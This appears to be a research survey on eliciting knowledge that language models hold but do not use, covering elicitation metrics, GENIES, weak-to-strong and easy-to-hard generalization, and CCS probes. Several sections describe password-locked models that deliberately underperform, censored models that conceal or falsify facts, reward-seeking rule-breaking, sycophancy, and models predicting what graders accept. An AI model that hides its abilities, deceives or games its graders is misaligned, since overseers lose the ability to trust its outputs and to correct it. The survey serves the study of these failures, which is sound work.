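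Clymer and colleagues interpret the elicitation score as the proportion of questions within a model's ability that it answers correctly. This assumes that the target-tuned model correctly answers every question the source-tuned model does. In practice, each will get some questions right that the other gets wrong. If the source-tuned model scores 73% and the target-tuned model 80%, both may be right on as few as 53% of the questions. The source-tuned model would then correctly answer only 66% of the questions the target-tuned model gets right. A table of both models' results on each question shows the actual overlap.

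The floor also depends on the prompt. The same base model could produce both floors in the table, one with a careless prompt and the other with a good one. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reported notably poor accuracy from a strong model that had seen no worked examples, and attributed this to abilities the model was not yet fully using. If a better prompt would have raised the floor from 55% to 70%, most of the 18 points that seemed to come from tuning were available without tuning. The experimenter should therefore put effort into the prompt before measuring Z.

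### When the denominator is small

Performance gap recovered becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. Suppose each of the three models answers its own sample of 1,000 questions. With a floor of 55%, the score of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.86. With a floor of 70%, the score of 0.30 has an interval of about −0.05 to 0.65, which is too wide to be much use. The elicitation score's interval is 0.87 to 0.96 in both cases. The elicitation score and differential elicitation become unstable only when T is close to zero, which happens when the model can barely do the task even with labels.

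Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, when they compared nine ways of reading correct answers from a model's internal activity. They measured performance on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For questions about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and the share of the gap recovered ranged from −8.43 to −0.93. For questions about authors, the floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and the share recovered ranged from −23.80 to 5.38.

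A few values like these can badly distort an average. The best method's scores average 0.27 across the eleven datasets in the comparison. Mallen and colleagues instead averaged the underlying performance figures and then took the ratio, which gave 0.75.

The floor can lie above the ceiling. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), this happened on two of four tasks when Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B, making the score invalid for both. On a third task, a set of maths problems, the floor was 11.6% and the ceiling 12.6%, so a change of a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy moved the score by 0.1. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* found that variations in the score across supervisors gave no meaningful insight, and used plain accuracy in its main results. It is best to report S, Z and T alongside any ratio, so readers can see the size of the denominator.

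*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes the score in terms of error, which doesn't change its value, so errors of 45%, 27% and 20% again give 18/25 = 0.72. The paper also gives a useful ratio for developers who have a few correct labels: the error of a model tuned directly on those labels divided by the error of the model tuned with indirect supervision. If tuning on 50 labelled tone questions reduced the error to 24%, the ratio for the source-tuned model would be 24/27, or 0.89. A ratio below 1 means that the developers would do better to tune on the labels they have, even if indirect supervision recovers a large share of the gap.

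### What target labels teach

The ceiling is meant to show what the model already knew, but tuning on target labels almost certainly teaches it something new. Tuning on 5,000 labelled questions about tone could teach a model some French, such as that a certain idiom is scornful. It could also teach the model what the question means: that "tone" refers to the writer's attitude and that "irritated" counts as "angry". And if most of the furious sentences in the collection end with an exclamation mark, the model might learn to score well by looking for exclamation marks.

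All of this raises T and makes transfer look worse than it was. Suppose five of the ceiling's 80 points came from facts the model learned from the labels. The ceiling should then have been 75%, and the source-tuned model recovered 90% of the gap rather than 72%. With the higher floor, the same correction doubles the share recovered, from 30% to 60%.

Clymer and colleagues saw signs of this in their data. After tuning, the fairly small LLaMA-7B reached 99% on puzzles that give clues such as "F is denser than G" and ask, for example, which of seven materials is second densest. They suspected that the model had learned a procedure for this one task. In their tests of sycophancy, where a model agrees with the user instead of answering correctly, certain prompts correlated perfectly with the correct answers, so a model could learn the prompts and ignore the content.

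The definition of failure determines whether learning what a question means should count against the ceiling. In *Measuring and forecasting risks*, a call for research proposals, Steinhardt counts a failure as misalignment only if the model could have given a better answer and could have understood the prompt. By that standard, improvement after tuning on the target data or after clearer instructions is not evidence of misalignment. Steinhardt suggested looking for changes to the prompt that carry no information about the task. If a coding assistant writes working code when the surrounding code looks professional and buggy code when it looks like a beginner's, it evidently could have written working code in both cases. Anthropic's comparison of neutral and pressured questions follows the same logic. Such comparisons don't teach the model the answers, so they can't overstate its knowledge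 in that way, but they miss any knowledge that none of the prompts brings out.

#### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to use few labels. Clymer and colleagues tuned on at most 650 target examples because they reasoned that so small a set was more likely to draw out what the model already knew than to teach it something new. In another experiment, they replaced about six of 650 source examples with target examples, and the model's behaviour on the target changed completely for most of the shifts they tried. Six examples can't teach much about a subject, which suggests that labels often work by showing the model what the developers want.

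A cap on the number of labels can also make the ceiling too low. In one test, the better answer was always the shorter one in the source data and always the longer one in the target data. The model still preferred short answers even when the longer answer was better in 10% of its training examples. It could certainly tell which answer was longer, so a ceiling based on a few dozen labels would not have reflected that ability.

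Plotting T against the number of labels tells the experimenter more than relying on one cap. A jump after ten examples followed by a plateau suggests that the model already had the knowledge but wasn't using it, whereas a steady climb over thousands suggests that it is learning something new. The two overlap in practice, since later examples may also help a model use what it already knows.

Cleaning the target data removes cues, but only those that somebody has noticed. Clymer and colleagues built separate reference sets for some targets, such as a version of the sycophancy questions without the tell-tale prompts, and measured the ceiling on those. For most of their targets, the reference set was identical to the target set.

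They left to future work the more ambitious remedy of tuning the ceiling model on a wide variety of instructions instead of on the target task. Such a model would learn to answer what people ask without being taught any facts about French tone. Its answers might still not reflect everything it has learned, so this ceiling could be too low. Experimenters who can measure both ceilings should report both. If the varied-task ceiling is 76% and the target-label ceiling is 80%, the source-tuned model's elicitation score lies between 0.91 and 0.96, assuming the two ceilings bracket the model's real ability.

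### Test beds where the knowledge is present

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by using models they know have the relevant knowledge, either because they put it there or because it sometimes appears in the model's outputs.

**Quirky models.** Mallen and colleagues tuned eight base models on each of twelve datasets, making 96 models that answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic error if it contains Bob. For example, when a prompt containing Bob asks whether a city is a regional capital, the model answers whether the city is the largest in its region. In the addition task, it accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high.

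The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In the hardest test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one that followed Alice's scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between those scores. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Two methods that relied on the contrast between a statement and its negation, and used almost no labels, recovered 54%. They recovered only 15% and 36% when they also had access to Bob's questions and the hard ones.

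A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's questions recovered 98.4% of the gap, so the model's activations still contained nearly all the knowledge when it gave wrong answers. This ceiling is much more secure than those in most experiments. But a probe only shows what the activations contain, and the model may still output a different answer. The tuning had also rewarded correct answers in Alice's contexts, which may have made the truth easier to find than in an ordinary model.

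In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tuned models of about seven billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the hidden ability without using the password. Accuracy with the password is the ceiling, and measuring it takes no further tuning.

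The hidden abilities were easy to bring out with good demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, one worked example often recovered most of the performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because each correct letter carries little information. These results support the idea of a low-label ceiling, except for short answers.

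Demonstrations from one area also unlocked others. Tuning on one category of maths problem restored performance in every category, and unlocking also transferred between code and maths, even when each had its own password. But demonstrations from an area that the researchers had never locked had little effect. The model had apparently learned to perform badly in a certain range of cases, and tuning had to include examples from that range to undo this.

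Greenblatt and colleagues also tried RL without good demonstrations, rewarding the locked model for correct answers. In coding, this recovered most of the hidden ability if the locked model was imitating a reasonably competent one. It worked less well in maths, where the imitated model was so poor that the locked one rarely produced a correct answer to reward. When the locked model produced random text, training had nothing to reinforce. RL can therefore fail to bring out an ability that a model has, so a ceiling based on rewards alone may be too low.

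Greenblatt and colleagues doubted that natural cases would be so easy, because a password is a simple switch and training had made the good behaviour prominent once the password was given. In a toy version of the experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards.

**Models trained to withhold facts.** *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, March 2026) studies models whose developers had already trained them to conceal information. Qwen3 models from China often refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, or make false statements about them, but they occasionally answer correctly.

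The researchers generated 960 questions on twelve sensitive topics and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 90 for the final test. To get a list of true facts, they asked an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, each question 20 times. They kept facts that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model, which left more than 1,500. They then asked the Qwen models each question ten times and counted a fact as known if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

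The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, produced 26% of the facts by default and 73% after tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. The examples contained nothing about the censored topics, so they could not have taught the model these facts. This measurement is close to the varied-task ceiling that Clymer and colleagues proposed. The model knew at least 73% of the facts, so by default it produced at most 36% of those it knew (26/73).

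GPT-4.1-mini provides another reference point, but a less reliable one, since it may know facts that Qwen does not. The default score is low partly because the researchers chose questions that tend to produce false answers. It is also unclear why the tuning worked. Tuning on ordinary chat data also raised truthfulness, though by less, and so did filling the prompt with unrelated conversations. Some of these methods may have disrupted the model's tendency to censor without making it more honest. That hardly matters for estimating a ceiling, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the same method to improve transfer.

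The models could also identify their own false answers. When shown one of its answers as if another model had written it, a censored model judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Experimenters can use this check in almost any domain. If a model gives a wrong answer and then reliably marks it as wrong, ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the error.

### Ancient Greek accents

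None of these test beds quite matches the French experiment, because in each one somebody had trained the model to hide what it knew or to answer wrongly. A small public contest in April 2026 came closer. Its author, who had begun learning Ancient Greek, noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 made mistakes in a fill-in-the-blank textbook exercise but could correct them after some specific hints. The post *my unsupervised elicitation challenge* invited people who knew no Greek to get a correct answer out of the model. They could give it every Greek textbook in existence but could not tell it the answer, and giving it examples of failed attempts was against the spirit of the challenge.

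Later that month, *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* explained that the trouble was accents. Greek accents change with the neighbouring words. The word for "Greek" on its own is Ἑλληνικός, with an acute accent on the last vowel, but in "Greek word" it becomes Ἑλληνικὸς λόγος, with a grave. When Opus 4.6 filled in the blanks, it adjusted some of the accents but left others wrong. Yet it got all of them right when it translated an English version of the passage back into Greek, which is good evidence that it could apply the rules.

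More than 20 people sent in answers, and none of the attempts with Opus 4.6 succeeded. Ryan Greenblatt, who had co-led the password study, spent about $100 on computing without success. Most people asked the model to check its work, or generated many answers and asked it to pick the best. The author had the impression that these answers were on average worse than the model's reply to the exercise alone, because it almost never identified accents as something to check. After learning the solution, one entrant got a correct answer from the model by stressing how strict the grader was and how much room the model had to think.

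Then Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which solved the exercise on the first attempt once the author switched on its extended reasoning. The author guessed that the new model was more capable, and perhaps also split Greek text into more convenient pieces. A commenter compared the two models and found that they split the Greek in essentially the same way, which counts against the second explanation.

The case is some evidence against Christiano's doubt that models would overcome failures of this kind merely by getting smarter. But it is one exercise, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what else changed between the two versions. It also shows how a ceiling can mislead. Someone who knows Greek can get the right answer by giving a hint about accents and conclude that the knowledge is easy to elicit, but the people who need the answer don't know what hint to give.

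### Plotting the gap against model size

To find out whether larger models close the gap, the experimenter repeats the comparison on several sizes from one model family and plots Z, S and T as separate lines against the logarithm of model size. The gap is the vertical distance between the S and T lines. Showing all three lines matters because the gap can narrow when S rises or when T stops rising.

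In the table, a small model is followed by three possible results for a large one (all figures are invented):

| Model | Z | S | T | T − S | S/T | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 52% | 60% | 8 points | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Large, shrinking gap | 65% | 83% | 85% | 2 points | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Large, constant gap | 65% | 77% | 85% | 8 points | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Large, growing gap | 65% | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 0.82 | 0.25 |

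The source-tuned model becomes more accurate in every case, so a plot of S alone would look encouraging even when the model leaves more of its ability unused. The elicitation score can also make progress look better than it is. In the constant case, it rises from 0.87 to 0.91 only because the same eight-point gap is a smaller share of a higher ceiling.

A shrinking gap is encouraging, at least over the range of sizes tested. A constant gap suggests that greater capability does not make up for what the tuning left out. A growing gap is the most worrying, because developers would have to rely on models whose outputs omit a growing amount of what they have learned. It would fit the instrumental policy, since a larger model is better at predicting what graders will accept, but it could also come from the ceiling, if larger models learn more from the same target labels. Measuring T at each model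 size with different numbers of labels helps separate these explanations.

Steinhardt ranked a single example of a failure as the weakest evidence, knowing whether the failure grows or shrinks with scale as stronger, and a measured scaling curve as the strongest. By that ranking, the Greek exercise is only a start. In the quirky models, probes recovered a larger share of the gap when the base model was more capable. That trend is in the right direction, but it applies to probes, not to the models' answers.

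In a related setting, Adam-Day, Cundy and Gleave's *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* studied the use of a lie detector to send suspicious responses to trusted reviewers during training. Undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as models grew from one billion to 405 billion parameters. But the method was brittle when the detector's training data differed from the data used to tune the model, and could then flag a great many honest responses. A scaling curve from one source and target may not hold for another pair, so experimenters should plot each pair separately before drawing conclusions about size.

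## Training on tasks people can grade and testing on others

The source-tuned model gets no training on the target, so its target score measures how much of the intended behaviour transfers. GENIES, the 2023 benchmark that introduced the elicitation score, was the broadest early test of such models.

Clymer and colleagues tuned reward models to pick the better of two responses to an instruction, so random guessing scores 50%. Most of their results come from LLaMA-30B, which they tuned with LoRA, a common method that reduces the resources fine-tuning needs by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of extra ones.

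### Changes of task and traps

The researchers built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. Six categories hold "extreme" shifts, where the task changes a great deal but isn't designed to mislead the model. For example, a model might learn from cooking questions and then be tested on maths, or learn from English instructions and then be tested on Spanish ones. The other two categories hold "probing" shifts, which test whether the model has learned a particular wrong lesson.

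Tuning often transferred well across the extreme shifts. After tuning on Python problems, the model picked the right answer to 84% of US history questions, an elicitation score of 87%. Its elicitation score was 96% on problems in a version of Python with altered syntax. After tuning on easy visual puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones.

The probing shifts are evidence that the model had not learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction, though these results might suggest it had. In one set of questions, the instruction forbids something and mentions a reward for doing it anyway. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to use capital letters, even though capitals would earn $100. Models tuned on general instructions and exam questions often preferred the response that broke the rule to get the reward.

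The researchers also paired sources from the extreme shifts with targets from the probing ones:

| Source task | Target task | Floor | Source-tuned | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Obeying despite a reward for disobeying | 48% | 46% | 92% |
| Python | Avoiding common misconceptions | 41% | 59% | 94% |
| Python | Giving a wrong answer on request | 18% | 42% | 95% |
| US history | Being unhelpful on request | 14% | 12% | 100% |
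| Visual puzzles | Avoiding a tempting logical mistake | 37% | 13% | 100% |
| Visual puzzles | Not repeating a user's mistake | 52% | 94% | 97% |

A model tuned on Python judged history answers well but did worse than chance when the instructions asked for wrong answers. It had probably learned to recognise accurate, helpful answers whatever the instruction asked for. On ordinary questions, accurate, helpful answers are also the ones that follow the instruction, so the source data did not favour learning to recognise one over the other. Bad labels explain little of this, because the ceilings are high and a student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with about 94% of the labels.

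### A preference for predictable text

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, so familiar wording has lower perplexity than odd wording. The floor in GENIES is a rule that always chooses the response with lower perplexity under the base model, which requires no tuning. Across the shifts, the tuned model's performance had a correlation of 0.7 with the rule's. On individual target questions, the tuned model's answers matched the rule's 70% of the time and the correct label only 66% of the time.

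The ceiling was close to 100% for most targets and hardly correlated with the source-tuned scores. This is evidence against the idea that the two fail together because some questions are beyond the model.

Another simple explanation is that the model learned the rule from the source data. Good answers tend to be more predictable because there are fewer ways to be right than wrong. The rule alone picks the better response in 78% of source examples for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing ones. If models learned it there, they should follow it most closely after tuning on data where it works best, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak link (a correlation of 0.2). They also tried sources where the rule was usually wrong. A model that had learned to use predictability should then have preferred unpredictable responses, making the correlation negative, but the correlation disappeared.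 This doesn't quite rule out the explanation, because those sources were narrow and offered other cues, such as repeated phrases.

The researchers suggested, on evidence they called weak, that models come to rely on salient features, meaning properties of the data they already represent strongly. Pretraining text contains many helpful, agreeable writers, so "what such a writer would say" may be easier to learn than "what the instruction asks for".

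The explanation at least fits the results from larger models. Between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, accuracy on the extreme shifts rose faster than the floor, while accuracy on the probing shifts didn't improve on average. Clymer and colleagues checked whether larger models relied less on predictability and found that they relied on it more, since their mistakes overlapped more with the rule's mistakes. On an extreme shift, the answer a competent internet writer would give is usually correct, so a model that gets better at recognising such answers will score higher. The same skill may not help at all on a probing shift, where that answer and the correct one differ.

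Smaller models were a fair guide to which shifts would cause trouble for larger ones. Across the 69 shifts, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy correlated at 0.95 with the 13-billion model's and at 0.74 with the 3-billion model's. These models are all within about a factor of ten in size, so the pattern would need to be tested on today's largest models before assuming it holds for them.

### Reading a judgement from the activations

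For the benchmark, Clymer and colleagues selected 15 varied shifts on which standard fine-tuning had transferred badly, and compared seven tuning methods. The most successful, Mass Mean Shift, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It averages the model's activations on good and bad source responses separately, then subtracts the bad average from the good one to get a direction. It ranks new responses by how far they lie along that direction. Linear Artificial Tomography is similar but uses a different part of the network.

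| Method | Accuracy when trained on the target tasks | Differential elicitation in transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 86% | 12% |
| Linear Artificial Tomography | 84% | 9% |
| LoRA | 94% | 4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 61% | 1% |
| Prompt-tuning (training an artificial prompt) | 84% | −1% |
| Random guessing | 50% | −1% |

A method that matched the target-tuned model on every shift would score 48% in the last column. LoRA learned the target tasks best when given their labels, but its transfer score was only five points above random guessing. An experimenter choosing by accuracy on familiar data would have chosen LoRA.

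Mass Mean Shift's lead on the benchmark overstates its advantage over LoRA, since the researchers picked the 15 shifts partly because LoRA did badly on them. The two methods tied at 7% over all the extreme shifts, and Mass Mean Shift led by 14% to 9% over all the probing shifts. Its accuracy was near chance or worse on 6 of the 15 benchmark shifts.

Nearly two-thirds of Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA in the shift-by-shift results comes from the test that rewards short answers in the source data and long ones in the target. LoRA chose the short answer almost every time. Mass Mean Shift, which reads the model's activations, was right on roughly 60% of questions. That is far better than LoRA but only slightly better than chance, so the method removed the strong preference for short answers but produced only a slight preference for long ones.

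### From easy questions to hard ones

GENIES included a few shifts in difficulty, which matter because people can label easy questions more cheaply and reliably than hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-70B on hard questions after giving it easy examples, hard examples or none. Their questions ranged from third-grade science to college physics and included trivia and maths word problems. In the main experiment they put eight or ten examples in the model's prompt, and in others they tuned it on 160.

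Easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of the performance gap between using no examples and using hard ones. This held for six human measures of difficulty, including grade level and number of reasoning steps. Easy examples recovered less of the gap as the difference in difficulty between them and the test questions grew. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

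When hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending a fixed budget on easy labels more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard labels. The same was true when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

Ten science questions can't teach a model college physics, so the examples must mostly bring out knowledge it already has. The ceiling is measured with equally few hard examples and may be too low, so a score of 100% shows only that easy examples bring out as much knowledge as hard ones. Hase and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the model's pretraining data.

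#### What counts as hard

A larger study reached a much less cheerful conclusion. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by what models find hard. They collected the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β the question's difficulty. A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine.

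Tuning helped most at difficulty levels close to the one the model was tuned on. It helped less at more distant levels, and sometimes accuracy fell below that of the untuned model. On the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, for instance, tuning on the easiest tenth of questions helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. Tuning on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

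The definition of difficulty explains part of the disagreement. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one set of maths problems and at −0.08 in another. Many of the questions that Hase and colleagues counted as hard may therefore have been easy for Llama. Kordi and colleagues also started from models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so further tuning had less ability left to elicit. They reported gains over the floor but no ceiling, so the near-zero gains on school science questions may partly reflect a lack of room for improvement.

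Transfer can also fail when the test tasks are much harder for people than the training tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tuned models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on chess puzzles that human players find easy. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. The training sets contained tens of thousands of puzzles, so a shortage of data is an unlikely cause.

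How hard a task is for people is the right measure of difficulty for judging whether training on their labels will transfer to tasks they can't grade. But transfer probably also depends on how hard the target task is for the model, so it's necessary to know both.

#### Judging solutions instead of writing them

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, asked whether the ability to judge solutions might transfer to harder problems better than the ability to write them. They divided competition maths problems into easy (levels 1 to 3) and hard (levels 4 and 5). They trained a generator to write solutions and a reward model to check them step by step, using only the easy problems. The generator then wrote many solutions to each hard problem, and they chose the most common answer after weighting each solution by its reward model score. This weighted vote beat a simple majority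 vote, and its advantage was larger on hard problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% accuracy on a test of all five levels.

The researchers also used the reward model for RL, letting it score attempts at hard problems that had no answer key. A 7-billion-parameter model with human supervision only on easy problems scored 34.0% on a set of 500 problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model that had learned from all levels, a difference of five problems.

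Most of the improvement was on easy problems. In one series, RL raised accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems and from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones, a gain of seven problems out of 262. With a different training algorithm and dataset, letting the reward model score hard problems reduced accuracy on them from 14.9% to 10.7%. The evidence that a checker can pick out good solutions to harder problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that a model can learn to solve them from the checker's scores.

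#### Difficulty in recent RL

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested easy-to-hard transfer by training models on planning problems with few steps and evaluating them on longer ones. Every method except plain supervised tuning helped, and RL helped most. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative. Models seem to transfer much more easily to longer problems of a familiar kind than to familiar problems in a new form.

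*POPE* (2026) studies problems so hard that the model almost never solves them, which leaves RL with little to reward. The researchers mixed 256 easy problems with 256 hard ones, hoping that skills learned on the easy ones would help the model solve the hard ones. The model improved faster at first, but its performance levelled off below what it reached when trained on the hard problems alone.

Developers who have a choice should probably train on a range of difficulties. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports an experiment in which student models wrote their own solutions and learned from a teacher model's feedback. Models trained only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely hard ones, generally did worse than those trained on a mixture. This advice doesn't help when there are no labels for hard problems, which is the case easy-to-hard research was meant to address.

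### Labels from a weaker model

Unlike easy-to-hard experiments, which use correct labels for easier tasks, weak-to-strong training uses labels for the target tasks themselves, and these labels are often wrong. Burns and colleagues first tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then tuned a large model on those labels and compared it with a copy tuned on correct labels. The small model stands in for a human supervisor, and the large one for an AI that knows more than its supervisor.

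The large models nearly always outperformed their supervisors. How much of the gap they recovered depended on the task:

- On 22 language benchmarks, they recovered more than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and the largest often recovered over 50%.
- On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors.
- On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10%.

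The last result is the most relevant to actual practice, and it is the worst.

A student model can outperform its supervisor because the labels only have to show it which of its existing abilities to use. But it may also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes, which is a small-scale version of the instrumental policy. Burns and colleagues found that when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often peaked partway through training and then fell as it fitted the wrong labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, though finding the peak requires correct labels.

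Their best remedy on these tasks was to let the student trust itself. During training, the target for each example becomes a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict,

where the verdict is the student's current prediction rounded to yes or no. Suppose the supervisor gives a 60% chance that a letter is angry, while the student's verdict is no. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15, so the supervisor's opinion barely counts. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method suits yes-or-no questions with roughly known proportions of each answer, and it offers no protection when the student is confidently wrong.

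Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, which is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warned that small models make odd mistakes that may be hard for a large model to imitate. Human mistakes are common in the pretraining data, so a future model might imitate them easily. Burns and colleagues also shared Christiano's concern that pretraining text makes transfer look easier than it will be on superhuman tasks.

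#### Later replications and failures

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeats the experiment with open models, using 12 model pairs and 15 of the original language tasks. It attributes the gains to complementary knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75% if their knowledge differs. On this account, weak-to-strong training gives the student some new knowledge as well as drawing out what it already has.

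Other results are less favourable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) examines supervisors that must label unfamiliar data, as people would if they had to judge work outside their field. In tests with corrupted images, the student performed worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

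One partial solution is to ignore the supervisor's labels on questions the student can already answer correctly. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains a classifier to identify these questions. After training only on school science questions, the classifier still worked to some degree on reading comprehension, common sense and maths. But the classifier is also tuned on the source tasks, so it may not be reliable on target tasks that are very different.

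### Supervised tuning and RL

Even when the correct answers are fixed, developers can choose between supervised tuning, where the model imitates worked solutions, and RL, where a program checks the model's own solutions against an answer key.

Many researchers concluded in 2025 that RL transfers better than supervised tuning. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reviews several comparisons of the two. In one, Chu and colleagues (2025) found that, on a card game and a navigation task, supervised models tended to memorise their training data while RL models coped better with unfamiliar versions of the tasks. In another, on medical questions, RL was eight points more accurate than supervised tuning out of distribution. A common explanation is that RL reinforces what the model already does, so it changes the model less than training it to imitate someone else's solutions.

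Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran an unusually well-controlled comparison. They tuned versions of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 examples or prompts each and tested every version on several kinds of task. The scores in the table are percentages. The chat score is a win rate judged by another model, so it measures approval more than correctness.

| Tuning | Maths (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Coding (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
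|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Supervised, maths | 65.8 | 10.1 | 62.2 | 5.2 |
| Supervised, chat | 46.2 | 30.8 | 64.6 | 2.6 |
| RL, maths with an answer key | 79.8 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| RL, chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

RL on maths raised the coding score by 24 points, although the training set contained almost no programming. It did not change the science score. Testing on only one of these subjects would therefore give a misleading picture of how well the training transfers.

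The last row makes the coding result harder to interpret. RL on chat, using a reward model that had no access to correct answers, improved coding just as much, so the gain can't depend on checking the maths answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already encode some idea of correctness. It is also possible that many kinds of RL bring out the same unused abilities in a base model, which would make the choice of source task less important than it seems.

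The supervised results are too poor to show which method is better. Supervised tuning on maths made the model worse at maths, and its science score is far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. A score that low suggests a problem with the form of its answers as well as their content.

Whether supervised tuning generalises can depend on the training settings and the skill being tested. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compares two learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for tuning Qwen3-14B-Base on worked solutions. After one pass through the data at the lower rate, the model's score on a coding test fell from 37.5% to 34.4%. At the higher rate it rose to 42.2%, and scores on two broad sets of exam questions also rose. But the model's score for following precise instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to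 40.5% at the lower one. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that, with appropriate data, plain supervised tuning can match or beat RL on unfamiliar tasks.

If supervised tuning goes well, RL may add little. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 problems about diagnosing failures in AI training runs and applied supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. The RL stage added 0.22 points on familiar problems (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones (0.02 to 0.68). The second gain is probably real but too small for most developers to notice.

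Sagtani and Garg think this happened because their RL algorithm had nothing better to reinforce. The algorithm samples several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones, but after supervised tuning, most of the remaining errors were the same in every sample. An experimenter can check for this before running RL by sampling a dozen answers to each source question the model failed. If none of them is correct, more of the same training is unlikely to help.

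## Training for coherence compared with training on correct answers

Christiano also proposed rewarding answers to the target questions for being coherent, without checking that they are true. The closest tests so far use yes-or-no questions instead of explanations of French. The experimenters know the correct answers but withhold them during training, so the only signal is how well the model's answers fit together. They then compare the resulting model with a version trained on the correct answers.

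### A statement and its negation

The simplest coherence rule is that a statement and its negation can't both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method based on this rule, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS trains a probe to read answers from the model's activations, without changing the model itself.

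For each question, the experimenter writes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations on both. The most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

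[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, because otherwise a probe could get zero loss by outputting 0.5 every time. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

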